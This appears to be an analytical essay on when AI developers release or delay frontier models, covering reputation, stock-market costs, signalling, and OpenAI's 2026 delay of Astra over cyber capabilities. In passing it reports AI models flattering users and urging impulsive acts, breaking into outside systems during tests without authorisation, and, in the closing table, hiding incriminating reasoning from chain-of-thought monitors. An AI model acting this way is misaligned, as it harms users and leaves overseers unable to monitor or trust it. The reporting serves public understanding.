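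Developers rarely disclose how long they wait between finishing a model and releasing it, though this would be the most useful figure. The wait was about seven months for GPT-4. For GPT-5.2, the public knows only that customers had the model for "several weeks" before release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a model of its class, so a long wait is still possible in a crowded market. To find out whether rivals shorten these waits, researchers would need the dates when training ended for many models, including some whose developers had just been surprised by a competitor.

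A dated launch plan from before the surprise would be better still, because it would show what the company meant to do. Failing that, researchers could look for times when something unexpectedly held a rival back, and see whether the other developer slowed down. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was nearly such a case. But the US government limited access to GPT-5.6 the same month, and The Information reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff officials would approve customers one by one. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. Because officials were controlling access, that date can't show what OpenAI would have done while its rival's best model was off the market.

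## How does the fear of a bad launch change the date?

A launch can damage a developer's reputation if the model has a visible fault, works but disappoints people, or comes out after the announced date. More testing time makes a fault less likely and sometimes prevents disappointment, but it also makes the developer more likely to miss an announced date. Concern for reputation can therefore lead a developer to launch either earlier or later.

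### Releasing something faulty

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google cited its reputation as a reason for caution. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because it had more to lose from wrong answers. Google had its own chatbot technology but had not released it to the general public.

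On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day, a fall of almost 8%. The public couldn't use Bard until 21 March.

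The mistake probably doesn't account for the whole fall. Microsoft had presented a search chatbot the day before, and investors were already asking whether Google would lose searches to it. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, but they attracted much less attention. One wrong sentence may have cost Google so much because it seemed to confirm that the company had fallen behind. If so, concern for its reputation first led Google to hold its chatbot back and then, once ChatGPT had made the company look slow, to hurry the announcement.

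OpenAI's best-known faulty launch was an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

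OpenAI had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training. It believes this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later described that decision as the wrong call.

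More weeks of the same tests would not have helped much, because people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them. For this fault, the chance that a private test catches the problem, which Choi and colleagues call β, was close to zero. Full release revealed it in about two days. This is a fairly clear case of learning through use, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many of them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) before the withdrawal that it was "concerning" for the company to deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted.

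OpenAI responded with rules that should slow its launches. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a release, even if user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier. It did not say how much time this would add.

### Releasing something disappointing

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It advertised Maverick's high position on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But Meta had earned that position with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version that developers could download ranked far lower. Meta denied rumours that it had trained the models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the work, blamed reports of uneven quality on the speed of the launch. He said Meta had released the models as soon as they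 were ready, and other companies needed several days to set them up properly.

Before the launch, The Information reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because of weak results in reasoning and mathematics. If the report is right, the delays did not prevent a poor reception.

Meta also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which it said was still in training, but announced no release date. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had moved its internal target from April to June and then to autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release. Meta never released it. The company had reason to avoid a second disappointment after Llama 4's reception, but the delay is only weak evidence of concern for reputation. A model that is expensive to run and barely better than its predecessor may not be worth releasing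 regardless of how people would receive it.

GPT-5 disappointed many users even though it led Epoch AI's capability index when OpenAI launched it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT at the same time, and users protested, many because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Altman also said GPT-5 had seemed less intelligent than it was on the first day because the system that chooses which version of the model answers each question had failed. He later admitted to reporters that OpenAI had mishandled parts of the launch.

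Delaying GPT-5 might have given OpenAI time to fix the faulty switching system. A delay would not have helped users who wanted GPT-4o back, because OpenAI had chosen to remove it. It also would not have lowered expectations, which were already very high more than two years after GPT-4 and might have risen further with another few months of waiting.

### Missing an announced date

Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro is the best-documented case of a developer missing a date it had announced itself. In May 2026 Google launched a smaller, cheaper model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and wrote in the announcement, *Gemini 3.5*, that staff were already using 3.5 Pro and that "we look forward to rolling it out next month". Google did not launch it in June. In mid-July a spokesperson told Reuters that the company was testing the model with partners and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". Google did not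 publicly say that the model had failed an internal standard, but on 22 July its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged to analysts that the company needed to improve in coding, as Sophia and Cai reported in *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*.

Press reports, mostly from unnamed staff, are more specific about the causes:

| When | What reporters were told |
|---|---|
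| Late June | Google had moved the launch to July to gather feedback from early testers |
| Mid-July | The model was months behind schedule because its coding fell short of internal goals |
| Late July | Low morale was contributing to delays |
| August | Google might have shelved the model |
| Early September | Google had discarded candidates that improved too little on Flash |

Business Insider published the June report, and IT之家's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026) summarised it. Bloomberg's July account of the coding problem came from ten current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a fuller summary of the same story, adds that Google changed the model's training data in late June and was disappointed by the result. It also mentions how many people inside Google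 have a say in a launch. Half a dozen current and former staff described the morale problem in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Google had shelved the model, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) relayed the Wall Street Journal's report about the discarded candidates.

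These accounts are reasonably consistent. A model that was already "months" late in mid-July must have had an internal target well before the end of June, so Google was probably behind schedule when it promised a June launch. Sophia and Singh, in *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings*, described 3.5 Pro as built especially to catch up in coding and in tasks a model carries out by itself. A version that was weak at coding would have failed at its main purpose, and Google seems to have preferred a late release to a disappointing one.

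Google's own smaller models may have made the decision to release 3.5 Pro harder. Google released four Flash models between May and early September, and each one raised the standard that 3.5 Pro had to beat. Shao also points out that computing capacity was short and that modifying Flash required less of it. The talks with the US government could also have contributed to the delay, since officials had held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. Reputation was therefore one of several reasons for the delay, and no published evidence shows how much it mattered.

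Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" on 3 September. By then Google was training Gemini 4, and Pichai had said that the next generation would need "much larger base models" (9to5Google, 2026). The first of these, Gemini 4 Carbon, began rolling out around 10 November (dpa-AFX, *Alphabet Rolls Out Gemini 4 Carbon For Complex AI Tasks*, 2026), more than four months after the end of June. Eight days later, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a cheaper model for coding and analysis.

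### What does a delay cost in the stock market?

Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal measured the cost of missed dates in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997). For 101 firms that had publicly announced delays to promised products, they compared the share price around the announcement with the price they would otherwise have expected. The firms lost 5.25% of their market value on average, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars.

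The products were not AI models, but Singhal has given a reason to expect large losses in a fast-moving industry. In a Georgia Tech article about the pair's later work, he pointed to short product life cycles and intense competition in software and hardware. Dean Ball similarly argues that a frontier model has only a few months to earn back its costs.

Alphabet's shares fell when Bloomberg reported the Gemini delay on 16 July. Reuters put the fall at nearly 3%, 凤凰网科技 at up to 3.2% during the day, and TechNews' *Gemini 3.5 Pro 傳延後數月發布，Alphabet 股價挫 4.4%* (2026) at 4.4%. All three figures are below Hendricks and Singhal's average, which is unsurprising because Alphabet earns most of its money from other products. But even 3% of Alphabet is worth tens of billions of dollars.

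None of these figures isolates the cost of being late. They don't subtract the overall market's movement, and investors learned from the same report that the model was weak at coding and that staff were frustrated. The shares fell by more than 3% again after the earnings call on 22 July, but Alphabet had also just raised its planned capital spending by $15 billion. Hendricks and Singhal's average has a similar problem, because a delay often means that something is wrong with the product. The firms would have lost some of the 5.25% anyway if they had launched on time and customers had found the faults.

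Research on AI launches hasn't filled this gap. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, the study of frontier releases mentioned earlier, does not measure what a late or poor launch costs the developer. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when it launched GPT-5, so there was no share price to study.

### What can outsiders infer from the date?

Investors may also treat the timing as information. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) studies this in politics. An opposition party obtains damaging material about a president at some random time before an election, and knows whether it is real or fake. If the party publishes early, voters have longer to find out which it is. A party with a real scandal therefore publishes at once, while a party with a fake one tends to wait, and voters learn to distrust scandals that break just before the vote.

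The same mathematics can describe a developer whose model is either sound or secretly flawed. Suppose investors will decide at the end of the year whether to fund the company, and at first think it equally likely that the model is sound or flawed. The model becomes ready at a random time, with a 63% chance of being ready within the year. Once it is public, outsiders take six months on average to discover a flaw, and they never condemn a sound model by mistake. Using the formulas from the paper, and calling the probability that investors give to a sound model "trust", the results are:

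| Launch | Trust on launch day | Chance that a flaw comes out by year end | Trust at year end if no flaw appears | Average year-end trust for a flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 22% |
| Month 6 | 81% | 63% | 92% | 34% |
| Month 9 | 43% | 39% | 56% | 34% |
| Year end, or never | 34% | 0% | 34% | 34% |

A developer that launches a flawed model in month 6 has a 37% chance of reaching the end of the year without exposure. If it does, investors think the model is 92% likely to be sound. Counting exposure as zero, their confidence averages 0.37 × 0.92, or 34%, the same as if the developer had stayed silent. If launching in month 6 gave a better average, more developers would release flawed models then, and investors would trust launches in that month less until the advantage disappeared. In the first five and a half months, even complete trust wouldn't make up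 for the risk of exposure, so developers release only sound models.

Over the year, 63% of sound models come out but only 28% of flawed ones, so a year of silence from a developer lowers trust that its model is sound from 50% to 34%. Silence doesn't prove the model is flawed, because the other 37% of developers with sound models have nothing ready by the end of the year.

Two further results also apply to AI. A developer with a flawed model waits longer if investors thought well of the company to begin with, because it has more reputation to lose. This resembles Dean's argument about Google and start-ups. The developer also waits longer if outsiders find flaws quickly. If they took four days on average to find a flaw, instead of six months, it would hold back until the last five days of the year. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so an obvious fault can come out that fast, as the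 GPT-4o update's flattery did, but a subtle security weakness could stay hidden for much longer.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Gratton and colleagues examined 15 scandals involving US presidents and found that fake ones tended to appear later, but the result for the full presidential term was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The theory also predicts that companies with better prospects will leave a longer gap between announcing their first public sale of shares and the first day of trading. The data fitted this prediction when Gratton and colleagues judged 403 companies by their returns over five years, but the tests rejected the predicted pattern when they judged 529 companies over three years. Gratton and colleagues acknowledge that a bad firm might act later simply because its opportunity came later.

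The theory fits AI developers badly in several ways. It assumes that a developer cares only about its reputation on one date, but real developers also earn money from sales and have to deal with customers long afterwards. It also assumes that waiting can't improve the product, so a delay can hide a flaw but not fix it. Google, however, was apparently using its delay to improve 3.5 Pro's coding. Outsiders had also already tried the model through partner tests and on LMArena, so they could scrutinize it without a launch.

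The theory also assumes that the developer knows something about the model's quality that outsiders don't. Gratton and colleagues show that their results hold even if this knowledge is imperfect. But OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because it mostly believed the update was good, so customers could have learned little about the flaw from an early date. In the theory, scrutiny also always helps a sound product. But if a model is dangerous because it works extremely well, scrutiny may make customers more confident and governments more worried.

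### When does a promise hurry a launch?

A public release date changes the decision because missing it does additional harm. Suppose a developer would lose 100 units from a visible failure and 3 units in sales from each month of delay. Further work lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 12% after one month, 8% after two and 6% after three. If the developer has promised a date, it loses another 10 units by missing it, however long the delay.

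| Launch | Chance of failure | Expected cost without a promise | Expected cost with a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the planned date | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| One month late | 12% | 15 | 25 |
| Two months late | 8% | 14 | 24 |
| Three months late | 6% | 15 | 25 |

The developer should wait two months if it hasn't promised a launch date, but if it has, it should launch on the planned date and accept a 20% chance of failure. In that case, the fear of missing the date outweighs the fear of a fault, even though a fault would do ten times as much damage as a missed date.

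If something such as a shortage of chips makes the developer miss the date, the promise no longer gives it a reason to hurry. It has already lost the 10 units, and a second month of work reduces the expected loss from failure by 4 while adding only 3 in other losses. Mitchell, in a thesis on product delays that includes a study of Boeing's 787 aircraft, found that the first delay reduced market value more than a further one. This is consistent with the idea that much of the loss comes from breaking the promise. It could also help explain why Google did not rush out a weak 3.5 Pro in July after missing June.

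The calculation changes if each month of delay makes a developer look less able to compete. Google was in that position before it announced Bard, and again in July 2026, when analysts pressed Pichai about the pace of its releases. If looking slow did 10 units of harm a month on top of the lost sales, the developer in the example should launch on the planned date even if it had promised nothing. A developer is more likely to delay a launch to protect its reputation when customers already trust it, it knows of a fault that more work would fix, and nobody outside is waiting for a particular day.

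A developer has more freedom to move a launch if it says less about the date. Pichai told analysts in July that people would be pleased with Gemini 4, but his reported remarks did not include a launch month. There was no public deadline for the first Gemini 4 model, which came out in November.

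## Does holding a model back earn trust?

Missing the June date for Gemini 3.5 Pro made Google look weak. But a delay can improve a developer's reputation if outsiders believe the developer gave up sales to make a model safer. They have good reason to believe this only if a less careful company would not have made the same sacrifice. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI and distinguished four kinds of cost. A company can make a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break, or spend money it can't recover on something like a testing facility. It can also take on an ongoing cost, or pay up front for something that may eventually earn the money back, such as a model whose workings are easier to interpret. A developer that holds back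 a finished model mainly takes on an ongoing cost, because it loses sales every week.

### Which firms would wait?

In a hypothetical industry, half the firms are careful, half are careless, and customers can't tell which is which. Each firm has just finished a model. A careful firm loses $10 million in revenue for each month it delays release. A careless firm loses $25 million, because it would have sold the model for every use from the first day, while a careful one would have left out the riskiest uses until its safeguards were ready. A two-month delay costs a careful firm $20 million and a careless one $50 million.

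Customers pay more to a firm they trust to be careful. If they are certain that it is careful, the firm earns extra revenue T. If they think it is 50% likely to be careful, it earns half of T, and if they are sure it is careless, it earns nothing extra.

| T | Careful firms | Careless firms | Chance that a firm that waits is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Release | Release | Nobody waits |
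| $40 million | Wait | Release | 100% |
| $75 million | Wait | Half wait | 67% |
| $120 million | Wait | Wait | 50% |

When T is $40 million, a careful firm gains $20 million on balance by waiting, while a careless firm would lose $10 million. The careless firm therefore releases at once, so customers can trust any firm that waits.

When T is $120 million, a careless firm gains by waiting as a careful firm does. Even if customers think a firm that waits is only 50% likely to be careful, their trust is worth $60 million, which is more than the delay costs a careless firm. Both kinds of firm therefore wait, and customers can't use the delay to tell them apart. A careful firm still has to wait, because customers would take it for a careless one if it didn't.

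A careful firm could set itself apart by waiting longer. A delay of just under five months would cost a careless firm the full $120 million, so it would gain nothing by copying. The careful firm would lose $48 million and keep $72 million, compared with $40 million when everyone waits two months. The more trust is worth, the longer a careful firm may have to wait to prove itself, even if it finished its safety work long before.

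This argument works only if waiting costs careful firms less than careless ones. If both kinds lost $25 million a month, outsiders could not tell them apart by how long they waited. In practice, a careful company with an excellent model could lose more by waiting than a careless one with a mediocre model. The careless company would then find it easier to look patient.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research and did not launch it commercially until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic said that month that it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress in AI, and was now deploying it because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

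*Decoding Intentions* treated Anthropic's delay as a costly signal. It argued, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. OpenAI came off worse. It had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but the report judged that the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed this evidence of care. But hardly anyone noticed Anthropic's signal. The company had explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website.

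In hindsight, Anthropic lost a great deal by delaying Claude, because ChatGPT took the place in the market that Claude might have had. But the strength of a signal depends on how much a company expects to lose when it decides. OpenAI's own leaders were not very impressed by ChatGPT before they launched it, so Anthropic may not have thought it was giving up much. On the other hand, Anthropic did not publicise the delay while it was happening, so the delay is hard to explain as marketing. I think this makes it better evidence of good intentions than a publicised delay would have been, though it also earned less trust.

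A company that holds a model back once has not promised to do so again, but some outsiders took it that way. People who had discussed Anthropic's plans with the company came away believing that it would only ever sell second-best models. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which beat GPT-4 on many published tests.

Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman objected to the paper. According to a New York Times story relayed by Futurism, he told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her and that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The New Yorker, as recounted by The Decoder, reported that he then set directors against one another to get her off the board. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days and Toner left. She later said that the press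 had overplayed the paper. One of her other complaints was that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman evidently thought that regulators might care how two companies' release decisions compared, whatever part the paper played in his dismissal.

### Is "too dangerous to release" an advertisement?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce convincing fake text. Anima Anandkumar, an AI researcher then at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping the model and spreading fear while making it harder for other scientists to check the work. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the company did not claim to know the right answer and was trying to find better rules for publishing such research. OpenAI published the full model that November and said it had seen no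 strong evidence of misuse.

Delaying the full release of GPT-2 was a weak signal of restraint because OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models. It lost almost no revenue by waiting, and it got a lot of publicity.

The same argument came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima described sceptics who saw the limited release as a possible marketing ploy. David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, has more broadly accused Anthropic's leaders of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning the use of safety rules to hold back competitors. The blog Tech Trenches pointed out that Clark, who had defended the GPT-2 decision, was by then at Anthropic and co-wrote its June report on slowing AI development, which came three days after the company filed for a share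 listing.

Anthropic said it held the model back to give defenders a head start in repairing important software. AISI's tests on simulated networks confirmed that the danger was real, but the decision could also serve as advertising. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, said the project was a responsible safety initiative that was also good for the brand because it "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world."

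Publicity can destroy a signal even when everything the company says is accurate. In the earlier case, T was $40 million and only careful firms waited. If the publicity from announcing a dangerous model brings either kind of firm $35 million of business, a careless firm's net cost of delay falls to $15 million. It will then copy the careful firm even if customers are only half convinced, because half of T is $20 million, which is more than the delay costs. Every firm waits, so customers learn that the models are powerful but not which firms are careful.

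A developer that holds a model back without saying so, as Anthropic did in 2022, will get little credit for restraint because few people will notice. If it announces the delay, the publicity may offset the losses that made its restraint convincing.

### Customers, staff and governments

People draw different conclusions from the same delay. A bank's head of security may prefer a supplier that holds back a hacking tool, while a software company that wants the best coding model may buy one elsewhere.

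Staff are harder to impress because they can see the test results and know what else was holding up the launch, and they can also embarrass the company. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos clearly did not reassure everyone who worked there. Five months later, in September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that a colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

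Governments may react badly to restraint. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic had objected to using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were still in court over this in October. The dispute was not about a release date, but it is stronger evidence than Mythos that Anthropic will accept losses for some of its principles, because the losses are visible and the company could have avoided them by agreeing to the government's terms.

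### What do investors want?

Both companies moved towards selling shares to the public in 2026. OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, announced in June that it had confidentially filed for an IPO (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading in November after it raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

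A share listing could speed up or delay a model's release. Investors want growth, which favours selling new models quickly, but a disaster shortly before a listing could ruin it. In *The real reason not to IPO*, Albergotti (2026) recalled that both companies were once essentially research laboratories, free of pressure from Wall Street analysts. Altman told Fortune on 11 September that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", and ruled out a listing in 2026. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalypse than about present problems. OpenAI postponed only its share sale, and had launched GPT-6 Astra eight days before Altman's remarks.

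Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors on the prospectus cover that they do not automatically come first. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. This legally allows directors to delay a product for safety at shareholders' expense, but does not require them to. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of this legal structure.

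Ordinary shareholders also have little power to force a launch. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to provide more money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. A company with bills of that size needs rapid sales or willing investors. Expectations are also high. Mowshowitz described revenue growth of 45% in three months as "not good growth".

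*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also says that the dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to put off purchases. Such warnings are not costly signals, because they help protect a company from investor lawsuits and a careless firm would also have good reason to include them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

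If investors reward a reputation for care, a stock market listing makes trust more valuable, which gives a careless firm more temptation to hold a model back. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list when it announced Mythos. Its valuation more than doubled between April and May, but its annualized revenue had jumped to $30 billion before the announcement, so the rise does not show that investors were rewarding its restraint.

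### What could outsiders check?

A company that waits may be cautious, but it may also want attention, lack the chips to serve customers or have a product that doesn't work well enough. These explanations leave different evidence:

| Reason for the delay | What outsiders should find |
|---|---|
| Caution | The developer says which safeguards it is waiting for, and releases the model once outside testers find that they work |
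| Marketing | The developer sets no conditions for release, and outsiders can't confirm the danger |
| Too few chips | The developer also restricts its existing models, and the release follows new capacity or a cheaper version |
| Unready product | Early users report faults, and the developer keeps changing the model |

Outside tests make it unlikely that Mythos was empty hype or badly unfinished. Anthropic said in April that it was working on safeguards, and it added them to Fable 5 before the general release in June. That is consistent with caution, but Anthropic may also have been short of chips. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan in April that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the computing capacity to offer such a large model widely.

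A shortage matters because a firm without spare chips loses no money by waiting. If half of the careless firms in the example had no spare chips, they would wait regardless of what customers thought. With T at $40 million, the chance that a waiting firm is careful would fall from 100% to 67%. To interpret a delay, outsiders would need to know how much capacity the developer could use at the time, and announced deals are a poor guide to that. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguished capacity that Anthropic has contracted from capacity that has power, permits and a working connection.

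Dated records would be better evidence than public statements of why a company held a model back. An auditor could compare the day the model was ready to sell with the days the company found a danger, decided to wait and obtained enough chips. If the company recorded its safety objection while it had spare capacity and customers ready to pay, it probably did give up revenue for safety. The evidence would be stronger still if the company had published its condition for release before it knew the test results, because it could not have chosen the condition to suit its marketing.

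Even a complete halt can mislead outsiders about whether a company is restraining itself. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models in June, outsiders could hardly distinguish this from a pause the company had chosen. It suggests looking at when a pause begins and what it covers. A self-imposed pause should begin before release or at a threshold the company has already defined, and it should slow work on the next model rather than only withdrawing the last one.

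Outsiders should also ask how the company uses a model it won't sell. Anthropic gave up sales by holding back Mythos, but it could still use the model for research. In August it disclosed that it had no plan to release "Model 2", which appeared to be even stronger (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). The disclosure came in a risk report, which is a less obvious place to advertise than a launch announcement. But developers train many models that they never intend to sell, and they give up no sales by holding one of those back.

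## What happened when OpenAI could not rule out dangerous capabilities in Astra?

OpenAI intended to sell Astra, so it had something to lose when it delayed the model in August 2026. It published a statement at each stage of the delay. The statements give the company's own account of its motives, but they include enough dates and test results for outsiders to check parts of that account.

### The finding on 7 August

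OpenAI had already slowed its research before it became worried about Astra. In July, other OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

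After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed its previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

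Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the Preparedness Framework's rule on safeguards during development as a commitment to pause at the Critical threshold. OpenAI took a narrower step, stopping only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It continued the rest and monitored every use of Astra as an agent.

OpenAI imposed these restrictions based on a suspicion, which is a cautious way to use a threshold. The company would have lost some work if the suspicion had proved wrong, but waiting for proof would have meant that a model that might be very good at hacking kept running on systems that weren't ready for it.

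OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so it is hard to say how long the delay was. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of "their plans to delay the release", which suggests that it had at least a rough date in mind. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model and suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview for a similar reason in April, but that model was already finished.

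### The pause announced on 18 August

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs that had not yet moved to more secure systems. Smaller runs and product work continued.

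At least part of the training pause seems to have come before 6 August, when OpenAI first concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) placed the halt in July. These dates don't fit very well with the pause being a response to the finding about Astra, though many readers probably took it for one. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had made the work more urgent.

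By this time OpenAI was worried about more than hacking ability. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against the goals people had set them. OpenAI now wanted evidence of good behaviour throughout training and said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. It was therefore planning to rewrite its rules while applying them for the first time to a possibly Critical model. The changes it described would make the rules stricter, but nobody outside the company had to approve them.

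OpenAI said the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. The new monitoring is likely to cost more in the long run, because it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If a developer with a fixed number of chips monitored all its work at that rate, it would get about a sixth less done.

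### Why didn't Anthropic slow down?

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been more cautious than OpenAI in public.

Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models became more capable than it could control. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become "less safe" if one developer paused while others with weaker protections kept going. That argument assumes that the rivals of the developer that pauses have weaker protections, but one of the companies best placed to benefit from OpenAI's pause was Anthropic.

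The two companies' statements don't contradict each other. OpenAI stopped certain work because its research systems lacked controls it now wanted, and a developer that already had such controls would have no reason to stop. It is less clear that Anthropic had them. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. Anthropic was also judging its own protections, and it was holding back its own Model 2.

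Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 only two days before OpenAI launched Astra, though Axios had thought the disagreement might put the companies on different release schedules.

### Confirmation and launch

By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, a rating it had never given a model before (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

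The framework required OpenAI to protect against two dangers: attackers misusing Astra, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The company's own tests compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing when users try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Going after off-limits systems when set the hardest hacking tasks | 56% of tests | Never |
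| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |
| Keeping incriminating reasoning out of its written thoughts | Less able | More able |

The last row was bad news. OpenAI admitted at launch that Astra was harder than Sol to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A model whose reasoning reveals less could look better behaved than it is, so the good results in the other rows are weaker evidence if those tests relied on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

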